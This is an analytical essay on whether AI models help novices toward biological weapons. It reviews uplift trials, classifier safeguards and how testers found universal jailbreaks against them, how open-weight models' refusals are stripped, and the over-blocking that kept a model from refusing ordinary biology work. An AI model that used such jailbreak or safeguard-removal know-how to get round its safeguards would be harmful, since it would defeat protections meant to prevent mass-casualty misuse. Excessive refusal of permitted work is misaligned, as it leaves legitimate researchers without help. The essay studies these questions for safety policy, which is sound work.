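Participants in Active Site's trial mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they saw in the transcripts. The newer models also handle poorly worded questions much better, which matters more for a novice than for an expert. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift, and the reanalysis gives good reason to agree.

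Much of the evidence on 2026 models comes from testing the models alone. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (August 2026) gave nine models 149 tasks based on changes that scientists had made to published procedures during real experiments. Scientists do this kind of work routinely, but the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in reading raw experimental data. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI lists areas where models still fall short.

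*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, including handling samples and recovering from mistakes. Such automation could make hands-on skill matter less, but the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which a lone novice would not have. OpenAI says it has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

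Two experts in pandemic science also questioned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no safeguards. They used simple prompts to imitate someone with no specialized knowledge looking for ideas, and judged the model weak at coming up with new biological threats. This is mildly reassuring, but the usual fear is that novices will reproduce a threat experts already know.

Forecasters expect slow progress in the laboratory. After learning the trial's results, those surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of the group using AI would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the reanalysis showed how much bad advice had contributed to the failures. Many had also just learned that their first forecasts were too high, and they may have overcorrected. A repeat with current models would probably find more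 benefit than the first trial did, but nobody has a strong basis for saying how much more.

### A trial that could settle it

Finding people to run another trial is a bigger obstacle than the cost. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published lessons from one of the organizers of Active Site's trial. That trial cost $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for SecureBio's troubleshooting test and $2.9 million for another leading biology benchmark. A team of four worked on it for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. The organizer proposes a large trial every six months, with benchmarks to cover the models released in between. This schedule suits hosted models, because a developer can still tighten their safeguards if a trial finds a problem.

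The most useful trial would have three groups: one with the internet only, one with the models of mid-2025 and one with the best current models. Comparing old and new models in the same trial would show whether any improvement came from the models or from changes in the participants and tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a similar comparison in programming. People who worked with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours. A biology trial would also need the internet-only group, because a gain over an old model does not show how much AI helps a novice overall.

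Such a trial would also need to be bigger. Suppose 5% of people can complete the work with the internet alone. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 50 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. They would need about 140 to detect a rise to 15%, the ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario, and more than 400 to detect a rise to 10%. Active Site had about 76 in each group, enough to detect a large effect but not a moderate one.

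Participants should have three to six months, since Righetti's figures suggest that most successful graduates would need at least that long. They should practise with the models for more than four hours beforehand, as a determined person would. The harmless tasks should form one continuous project, and participants should plan for themselves what they need. Ho and Berg warn that a trial can overstate uplift if it provides facilities an attacker would lack, and understate it if it is too short or the participants are less motivated than an attacker. Longer trials with less help from the organizers would reduce both problems, though volunteers would still lack an attacker's motives.

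If people with current models finished no more often than the internet-only group, and the interval excluded a doubling of the completion rate, there would be little reason to think those models make novices much more dangerous. If current models helped and the older ones didn't, bad advice had been a large part of the barrier, and better models would probably weaken it further. If both AI groups planned well but stopped at the same hands-on step as the internet-only group, Ouagrham-Gormley's account of practical skill would look right, at least for novices.

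A result between these would be harder to act on. The organizer of Active Site's trial wants AI companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, and to think in advance about which results should trigger their use. A company that waited for the results could describe a rise in the success rate from 5% to 12% either as a doubling of the danger or as proof that almost nine in ten novices still fail.

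## Do refusals and classifiers stop novices, and at what cost to biologists?

Active Site ran its laboratory trial with misuse classifiers switched off, so the results show what a model can do for a novice when no classifier blocks its answers. Nobody appears to have published the same trial with classifiers on. Most of the evidence that classifiers work comes from people whom developers pay to try to break them, and it suggests that a developer can make sustained help very hard to get. The burden on biologists was small while Anthropic's classifiers covered a narrow set of known weapons, but it grew much larger in June 2026, when the company blocked almost all biology on its most capable public model.

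### From a refusal to a ban

The first safeguard is the model's own training to refuse dangerous questions. Refusals stop people who ask plainly, but they do much less against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that jailbreaks that get past most current models' refusals are widely known. A novice would only have to find one. When Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written attack prompts on a 2024 Claude model that had no classifiers, 86% succeeded.

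Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company builds the next layer, the classifier. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and forbid. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then writes many sample questions and answers for each category, and the researchers vary them, partly by translating them. They add harmless questions from a contractor and train a separate model to tell the categories apart. If the rules are too broad or too narrow, staff can rewrite them and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

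Classifiers check the answer as well as the request. In the first version, one classifier read the question and another read the answer as the model produced it, and neither saw what the other read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges the answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. To save money, the system first uses a cheap detector, called a probe, that reads the main model's internal signals while it writes. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a more expensive classifier.

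OpenAI also uses two tiers. Cunningham and colleagues describe the first as a fast classifier that checks only whether content is related to biology, and the second as a slower one that examines what the first flags. A biologist's ordinary questions therefore reach the second tier along with an attacker's, so how much the system hinders biologists depends on how well that tier distinguishes between them. Google DeepMind's models also have misuse classifiers, but Active Site's participants used versions without them.

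Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that when a request is blocked, the company's apps rerun it on an Opus model by default, tell the user, and stay on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing unusual.

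A false alarm does less harm when blocked questions go to a fallback model, since the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. But the fallback model also has to be safe. Opus 5, which now takes Fable's blocked biology questions, scored highest of the nine models that Sivakumar and colleagues tested on adapting laboratory procedures. A novice whose questions were sent there would still have a capable assistant, and Opus 5's own safeguards would have to block any questions about known weapons.

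As a last layer of protection, Anthropic can investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and it bans those it finds breaking its rules. Organized users can easily get around a ban. In one of the five biology cases Anthropic published in September 2026, the operator returned within days. A lone novice might know fewer ways to do this, though opening a new account takes no scientific skill.

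### A design built around months of help

Anthropic first applied its classifiers to a released model in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its CBRN-3 threshold implies that it was concerned about people with a basic technical background. Anthropic says in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that biosecurity experts told it making CBRN weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill and often fails. The experts thought AI would contribute mostly through repeated help over a long period.

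That advice determined what the classifiers were for. They initially covered only biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, their main target was the universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. They were not meant to defeat every jailbreak or to withhold single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula for sarin. By February 2026 the company was more specific, and expected a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

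Universal jailbreaks matter so much because a method that works on one question works on nearly all of them, so few blocked requests build up. A rough calculation shows how much harder it would be to rely on luck. Suppose a classifier misses 4.4% of disguised requests, the rate in Anthropic's first automated test, and each miss is random. The chance of getting five answers in a row would be about one in six million. Someone who kept retrying would need about 23 attempts for each answer, so getting two dozen answers would leave around 500 blocked requests on the account for the company to notice.

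This design offers less protection against a trained scientist who needs only one answer. It might also fail against a novice who gets a detailed plan in a single sitting and then works without the model. Anthropic says it can't rule this out, but expects that someone with months to work would gain far more from continuing help. The reanalysis of Active Site's trial supports that view. Many beginners went into the laboratory with the wrong materials, and a person who had only one session with a model couldn't ask it what had gone wrong.

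This design fits Anthropic's September 2026 statement that the classifier was meant to keep known, catastrophic weapons from novices. That purpose does not cover new toxins or most professional research. In its February *Risk Report*, Anthropic had similarly judged that its models could not yet give substantial help with novel weapons, and it had not extended its classifiers to all the uses that might contribute to them.

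### How well the classifiers hold

Anthropic has published more about its classifiers than about most of its other biological safeguards. The table compares the first published version with its successor. The successor's figures appear in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* and in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

| | First version (February 2025) | Successor (January 2026) |
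|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Blocked over 95% of 10,000 machine-written attack prompts | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts by human testers |
| Universal jailbreaks | One found in a week-long public challenge | None found in about 1,700 hours of testing |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of requests |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

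The first two rows cannot be compared directly because the tests were different. An earlier prototype had withstood two months of jailbreak attempts by 183 people, who could win up to $15,000, but it refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic then opened the revised version to the public, using eight questions about chemical weapons. It held for the first five days, but four people got through all eight questions in the last two days of the test. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

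In some ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have responded to the attempts it saw.

Testers tried to get the successor to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A weakness counted as serious if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. No single method worked on all eight. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version.

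A lone novice is unlikely to match those experts and is more likely to copy a method that someone skilled has published. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak against these classifiers since their launch nine months earlier. It pays up to $45,000 for new ones, partly so that people who find them report them instead of selling or sharing them. Anthropic acknowledged that fixing the weaknesses its testers had found privately took longer than it had hoped.

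Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues ran a difficult science test under two kinds of attack, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Novices would suffer most from such a drop because they are less able to notice mistakes. But the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy even less.

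The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% that Anthropic advertises. The 0.38-point increase came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 of them, and it was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a later build of the older design on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of requests. The successor's rate of 0.05% is about a third lower. The saving in computing is much more impressive, and it matters for safety because a classifier that needs little computing is easier to justify running on every request. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei put the cost of Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers at around 5% of the total cost of running the models.

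Together, these tests make it likely that a novice with no ready-made jailbreak would fail to get months of weapons advice from Anthropic's protected models. They measure only whether the models give detailed answers, not how much a novice would achieve with the answers that get past the safeguards. They also cover only one company's models, and a novice could try others.

### Fable 5 and the biology block

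Anthropic took a much broader approach with Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that requests in high-risk areas, including biology and cybersecurity, would mostly go to the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8. In practice, the classifier blocked nearly every biology question, whether or not it related to weapons.

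Anthropic concluded from its own tests that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. Its concerns had also expanded beyond novices to include sophisticated users who make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Because a classifier can't reliably identify these users, Anthropic blocked the whole subject.

Anthropic expected this to annoy legitimate users and went ahead because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. It also had a commercial reason. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months, while a crude one let programmers and everyone else outside biology start using the model immediately. Biologists therefore bore most of the inconvenience so that other people could have the model sooner.

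According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers left more than 95% of sessions unaffected. They could therefore have affected almost one session in 20. This figure includes blocks for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model, and a session can contain many requests, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests that the successor classifier refused on Sonnet 4.5. The difference is still large enough to suggest that Fable 5's users ran into safeguards far more often.

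Users complained that the model blocked harmless requests and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the over-blocking a running joke and quoted one observer's quip that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Working biologists had a more serious problem: Anthropic itself acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional research or drug development.

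In early August the company replaced the classifier. Staff had spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, with advice from internal and outside experts, and then retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, fallbacks on biology fell by about 85%. Patients asking about laboratory results and students learning biology should now rarely encounter one, and doctors can get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, as did some borderline questions that are probably harmless.

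An 85% fall means that 15 fallbacks remain for every 100 there used to be, but it doesn't show how many of those 15 are mistakes. It also doesn't show whether the new classifier lets more dangerous questions through. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which is a much vaguer result than the one for fallbacks.

Better engineering can fix only some of the remaining blocks. The classifier blocks students' homework questions by mistake, and a more accurate one would block fewer of them. But Anthropic intends it to block virologists' questions about virology, so a more accurate classifier would block those even more reliably. Virologists can regain access only if the company changes its policy or can identify them, as it proposes to do through trusted access.

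Newer Fable models have much the same restrictions. Anthropic's help page also covers Fable 5.2 and adds drug design to the blocked subjects, and the company still advises against using Fable models for professional biology. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model writes anything. A biologist with a legitimate question can therefore pay for both the blocked request and the answer from Opus.

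### Is the wider block worth it?

Critics can find some of their best material in Anthropic's own words and actions. In the February *Risk Report*, Anthropic considered extending its safeguards to every use that might contribute to a novel weapon. It warned of "serious costs to society" from slowing beneficial research, and was unsure whether any measure that made the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test. Less than four months later, it blocked almost all biology requests on its best public model.

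This is less of a contradiction than it seems, for two reasons. Fable 5 was more capable than the models the company was assessing in February, so there was more to protect. And because blocked requests go to an Opus model, biologists and anyone planning an attack lose only Fable 5's advantage over that model. The larger that advantage, the more the block both prevents misuse and hinders science. The block makes most sense if Fable 5's advantage is much greater in dangerous work than in medicine, but Anthropic blocked so much because the two overlap.

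Ouagrham-Gormley's argument from tacit knowledge is a stronger objection to the wide block than to the narrow classifier, which burdens biologists so little that even a modest chance of stopping someone could justify it. But her argument is weaker when applied to trained scientists, whom the wide block was partly meant to hinder.

Fable 5 also shows that much of the burden on biologists comes from guarding against people other than novices. The narrow classifier, which guards against beginners asking about known weapons, refuses about one request in 2,000. Most of the research that Fable 5 still blocks is work no beginner could do. If the narrow classifier could resist jailbreaks, a company that cared only about lone novices would have little reason to keep virologists from using its best model.

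### Why rare attackers mean many false alarms

Almost everyone who asks a chatbot about biology is harmless, so nearly all the questions a classifier blocks will be harmless too, even if it rarely makes a mistake. Let *r* be the share of questions that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous questions that the classifier blocks, and *f* the share of harmless questions that it blocks by mistake. The classifier then blocks *f*(1 − *r*) / (*s* × *r*) harmless questions for each dangerous one it blocks.

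Suppose a service receives 100 million questions and ten of them come from someone planning an attack. A classifier that catches 95% of dangerous questions would block nine or ten of those. If it also blocks 0.05% of harmless questions, it will stop about 50,000 of them, or roughly 5,300 for each dangerous one it blocks. The table repeats the calculation with other error rates, and with dangerous questions 100 times as common. The shares of dangerous questions are invented, since nobody has published the real share.

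| Harmless questions blocked by mistake | Per dangerous question blocked, if 1 in 10 million is dangerous | Per dangerous question blocked, if 1 in 100,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 40,000 | 400 |
| 0.05% | 5,300 | 53 |
| 0.001% | 105 | 1 |

Catching more attackers barely changes these figures. A classifier that caught every attacker but still wrongly blocked 0.05% of harmless questions would block 5,000 of them for each dangerous one in the first column. Developers can improve the ratio much more by lowering that error rate. Because almost all blocked questions are harmless, one block is very weak evidence against a user, and a company that banned people after a single block would ban almost only innocent users. Repeated blocks are stronger evidence, although a virologist using Fable 5 could be blocked many times in an ordinary week.

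Even if false alarms are rare across a whole service, they could be a regular nuisance to biologists. If professional biologists send 1% of all questions and receive all the false alarms, an overall false-alarm rate of 0.05% means that the system wrongly blocks 5% of their questions. The real distribution is probably less extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

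Blocking thousands of harmless questions for each dangerous one can still be worthwhile, because missing a dangerous question could do far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose each false alarm wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time. Blocking one dangerous question would then cost about $5,300. Righetti's average epidemic kills 2.5 million people, a loss of $25 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. On those figures, the block is worthwhile if it has more than about a one in five billion chance of preventing such an epidemic. If each false alarm instead costs a research team $1,000 in delays, the chance has to be above about one in five million.

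Nobody can estimate chances that small, and the calculation leaves out attackers who take their question to another company's model. Still, it suggests that annoyance alone is a weak argument against a narrow classifier. The case against a wide block depends on whether it delays treatments, because no other harm it causes could approach the scale of the harm it is meant to prevent.

### Numbers that companies could publish

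The most useful missing figure is the share of dangerous questions a classifier misses, measured by outsiders using questions the developer has not trained on. It should be reported separately for beginners using public jailbreaks and for experts with time and tools, because an average of the two would not show how well the classifier stops novices. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have both tested versions of Anthropic's system, so people with the necessary skills and clearance already exist. They could publish the rates without releasing the questions or the methods. For Fable 5, running the June and August classifiers on the same questions would show whether the 85% fall in fallbacks came with more misses.

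Tests can't show what gets through in everyday use. In 2025 Anthropic planned to measure this, along with the rate of false alarms, by running slower and more thorough checks on past conversations. By February 2026 it had given this work a lower priority because it had not found the results "actionable enough". That may be sensible for a team trying to stop attacks, but it leaves everyone else without a direct estimate of how often the classifiers fail.

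Independent biologists could review a random sample of blocked questions and judge how many were harmless. Anthropic says that biology is among the categories where its false alarm rates are lowest, so it evidently has some figures. Breaking them down by field would show whether a few specialties account for most of the false alarms. To measure what biologists lose in a fallback, scientists could also compare answers from Fable 5 and Opus 5 to the same harmless research questions without knowing which model wrote them.

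Companies could also report how many accounts they review for biological misuse and what they find. All five biology cases that Anthropic described in September involved working scientists. The company chose them because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how often novices attempt misuse. A count of apparent novices with harmful aims would replace the most speculative number in the table above.

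None of this would show directly whether the safeguards stop novices. To test that, researchers could give beginners the kind of written task on which AI has already produced large gains, and divide them into three groups: internet only, an unprotected model and a protected model. Because a classifier ignores harmless stand-in tasks, the developer would have to train a copy that treats a harmless subject, such as a safe laboratory bacterium, as forbidden. If the protected group did no better than the internet group, the classifier would have removed the model's benefit for people like them. If the protected group did nearly as well as the unprotected group, beginners would be getting past the classifier in ways that paid testers had missed, or getting what they needed from answers that the rules allow.

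## Does withholding model weights close the route?

A novice blocked by a closed model's refusals and classifiers can turn to an open-weight model instead. Withholding one model's weights doesn't close that route, because other developers publish models that are only months behind the best closed ones. It does delay novices' access to a model that capable, but hardly anyone has collected the evidence needed to judge how much the delay helps.

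### What a developer gives up

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall or monitor the copies, and other people can train the refusals away. A novice doesn't need the skill to do this because, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. (The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the open GLM models.) When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, an "uncensored" version of the smallest model appeared within two days.

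Open weights matter so much to the lone-novice threat model because Anthropic's safeguards rely partly on blocked requests building up on a beginner's account, and someone using a private copy of a model has no account to review.

The size of the largest open models is a partial obstacle to novices, because running them takes far more computing power than a home computer has. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. A novice would probably have to use a copy hosted by a company, which could run its own classifier. Hosting services and download sites are therefore among the few places where anyone can still check users, though Tse and colleagues warn that restrictions on use often disappear when people upload modified versions.

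Many open models also refuse less before anyone has tampered with them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models from ten developers on dangerous and harmless biology questions. Refusal rates on the dangerous questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model came close to the highest rate.

### An experiment without an internet-only group

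The best-known early case against open weights came from Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT and SecureBio. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to pose as bioterrorists who were open about their intent. Some had no biology training, and others were graduate students in synthetic biology. They had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. The researchers chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity to its descendants.

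Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2, the original and one without its safeguards. The original almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found the altered version much more helpful. Nobody obtained everything they would have needed, although one person came very close.

The researchers treated Llama 2's refusals as a stand-in for perfect safeguards on a much more capable future model. They argued that if refusals were easy to remove from Llama 2, safeguards would be easy to remove from the future model too, however good they were. They concluded that releasing the weights of sufficiently capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents.

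Critics objected that the experiment had no group using only the internet. It compared a model that refuses with one that answers, so it measured what refusals withhold but could not show whether the answers were any better than a search. Gopal and colleagues replied that they had never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere. They argued that a chatbot makes the information quicker to understand and makes a plan look feasible, which may affect what people attempt. That is plausible, but it is a claim about uplift, and testing it requires an internet-only group. The eight-week laboratory trial that included such a group found no detectable benefit from much stronger models.

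The first half of their argument has held up better, because nobody has shown that refusals survive a determined effort to remove them from published weights. So the dispute is now about how much the model can do without them.

Gopal and colleagues proposed liability rather than a ban. Developers who release weights or fail to secure them would be liable for catastrophic damage above a set threshold, no matter who causes it, much as the owners of nuclear plants are liable for accidents. Developers would have to carry insurance, with premiums that rise with a model's biological ability. A harmless model would cost little to release, and developers would have a reason to pay for good independent tests, because less uncertainty about the risk would lower their premiums. However, insurers would have to price an event that has never happened, using estimates that vary as widely as those in the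 forecasting surveys.

### More dangerous than what?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues turned the objection into a general method. They argued that analysts should assess an open model's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing technology. Under their method, an analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk and the defenses that exist without open models, shows what the open model adds, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions. They applied this method to earlier studies of several kinds of misuse, including bioweapons, and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

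The US government reached a similar position. In a July 2024 report required by President Biden's executive order, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open models or to rule out restrictions for good. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and keep the ability to act.

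Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already freely available. But it depends on the baseline. A developer that compares its model only with other open models can justify a release that adds a little risk beyond the best of them, and that release then becomes the baseline for the next developer. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 10%, the total would be about 2.6 times as high, though each increase looked small. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend for this reason.

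Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's biological risk as "Limited", which means no material increase in the threat compared with similar open models. The American company released Beam in November 2026 after making this assessment. On a SecureBio test about human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models, but the next best scored 60.7%, so Reflection AI's conclusion about marginal risk is reasonable. That conclusion does not establish whether the level of risk these models share is safe, and all 13 scored well above the 31% that SecureBio gives as a reference for human experts.

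### Testing the worst version

An open model's refusals may not last, so a developer learns little about its danger by testing it with the refusals intact. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the version that a capable attacker would want. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company's researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with open and closed models.

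The altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold, and was only slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI had therefore checked both an absolute threshold and how much the model added to those models, and the results contributed to its decision to release.

This was a much better test than questioning an unaltered model. How reassuring the result was still depended on the threshold, because o3 had also matched leading virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. The later laboratory trial, in which many participants used o3, suggests that OpenAI was probably right that a model of that level would not greatly improve a novice's chances in the laboratory.

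The bigger limitation is that the test covers only what OpenAI could do in 2025. Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that people can get much more ability out of a model than its developer measured under default conditions. A company can respond to such a discovery when the model runs on its own servers, but it can't change copies on other people's computers. Casper and colleagues also knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

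### Leaving the knowledge out

If safeguards added after training don't last, a developer can instead try to keep a model from learning the dangerous material. The main evidence that this works comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on roughly 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained some models on all the text and others on text from which automatic filters had removed documents related to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

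The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject but did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models resisted up to 300 million tokens of training on biothreat text. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, they were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training.

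That is the most promising result so far for keeping this knowledge out of open models, but filtering has limits. A larger model may work out from ordinary biology what the filter removed, and Reflection AI's Beam has about 500 billion total parameters, over 70 times as many as the models in the study. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. An AI agent that can search the web may find that information itself. Tse and colleagues add that researchers still don't know which training texts produce which abilities.

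Filtering biothreat text out of training data would also leave in most of the advice on ordinary laboratory work, because that advice appears throughout normal biology. This matters for the lone-novice case because the beginners in Active Site's trial failed at such work, often after choosing the wrong materials. David Manheim, speaking to Transformer, suggested excluding all training data on the microbiology of infectious diseases. He thinks this would make models "very hard to misuse" and accepts that they would be less useful for some research. A virologist would find such a model nearly as frustrating as Claude Fable 5 and could not apply for an exemption.

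Developers have started to filter training data for other dangers. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, removed hacking-related data from the training of its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". However, Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Leaving data out of the further training would not remove anything Kimi K3 had already learned, so this is probably a weaker measure than the one O'Brien and colleagues tested.

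### Open models in late 2026

Open models trail closed ones by a few months, though the gap depends on the task. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a biosecurity newsletter, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best open models had been about four months behind since January, on a generous definition of catching up. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

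The table shows how much the gap varies. The first two rows come from the launch announcement for Ergo, an open model Amazon released in December (Amazon, 2026). The third comes from a joint test by the American and British AI institutes, reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Test | Best open model in the comparison | Closed models |
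|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9% | Claude Opus 5.5, 71.3% |
| Scientific computing by AI agents (Terminal-Bench Science) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 35.7% | GPT-6 Astra, 67.9% |
| Hacking, July 2026 | Kimi K3, 32.2% | Average of top US models, 76.2% |

In the science test, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored about half as much as the best closed one. But it scored far more than GPT-5.5, a closed model from the spring of 2026, which scored 6.3%. A large gap in scores can therefore correspond to a lag of only a few months. Amazon left Anthropic's strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, out of this comparison, so the true gap is probably somewhat wider.

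None of these tests covers biology, and there is much less public information about open models in that area. Moonshot's announced precautions for Kimi K3.1 Pro were about hacking, and Amazon introduced Ergo as a model for software and business tasks. In mid-2025, Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from DeepSeek or Mistral. Some of the most detailed recent results come from a competitor, Reflection AI, which tested Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alongside Beam, but not Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 or Ergo.

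Reflection AI also measured refusals with SecureBio's test. Beam refused 64.6% of 398 high-risk requests and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Only two of the other models refused more than 36% of the high-risk requests, so a novice using most of these models would often get an answer without removing any safeguards. The report's biological tests used Beam as Reflection AI had trained it, not a version altered to reveal its most dangerous capabilities.

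In a small trial, the company gave 20 people without scientific backgrounds five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans against a list of necessary elements. Nine people with Beam and eight with Kimi K3 scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

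The trial can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. It had no internet-only group, so like the experiment by Gopal and colleagues it could not measure uplift. It was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. If a model enabled one novice in ten to write a workable plan, a group of ten would still contain no successes about 35% of the time. One person in ten did get a long way with Kimi K3, and in Righetti's model a ten-point rise in graduates' laboratory success raised the risk several times over. Writing a plan is much easier than succeeding in the laboratory, so the single high score isn't alarming, but it is a good reason to run a larger trial.

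A safeguard on a closed model therefore limits access only to capabilities that the best open model lacks. If open models are as much as a year behind in biology, someone can now download one about as capable as Claude Opus 4, the model that led Anthropic to turn on its stronger protections, and use it with no lasting safeguards.

### What the law asks

No major jurisdiction bans the release of powerful open weights, and the rules that exist mostly concern testing and disclosure.

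The European Union requires the most of open-model developers. Tse and colleagues explain that developers of open models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most powerful general models, must evaluate the models, run adversarial tests on them, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Someone who modifies a model enough to change its capabilities or risk significantly can take on the legal duties of a provider. This rule would be enforceable against a company that adapts a model, but hardly against an anonymous person who uploads a version with its refusals removed.

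In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. Draft export controls from October 2026 would restrict some AI hacking tools. Z.ai voluntarily went further with GLM-5.3. It gave vetted security partners access first, then opened the model more widely on its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

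The United States has leaned towards encouraging open models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration backed them for their value to business and research, and asked the Commerce Department's AI testing center to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, including biological ones. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. The law doesn't prohibit releasing a model, and its fullest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

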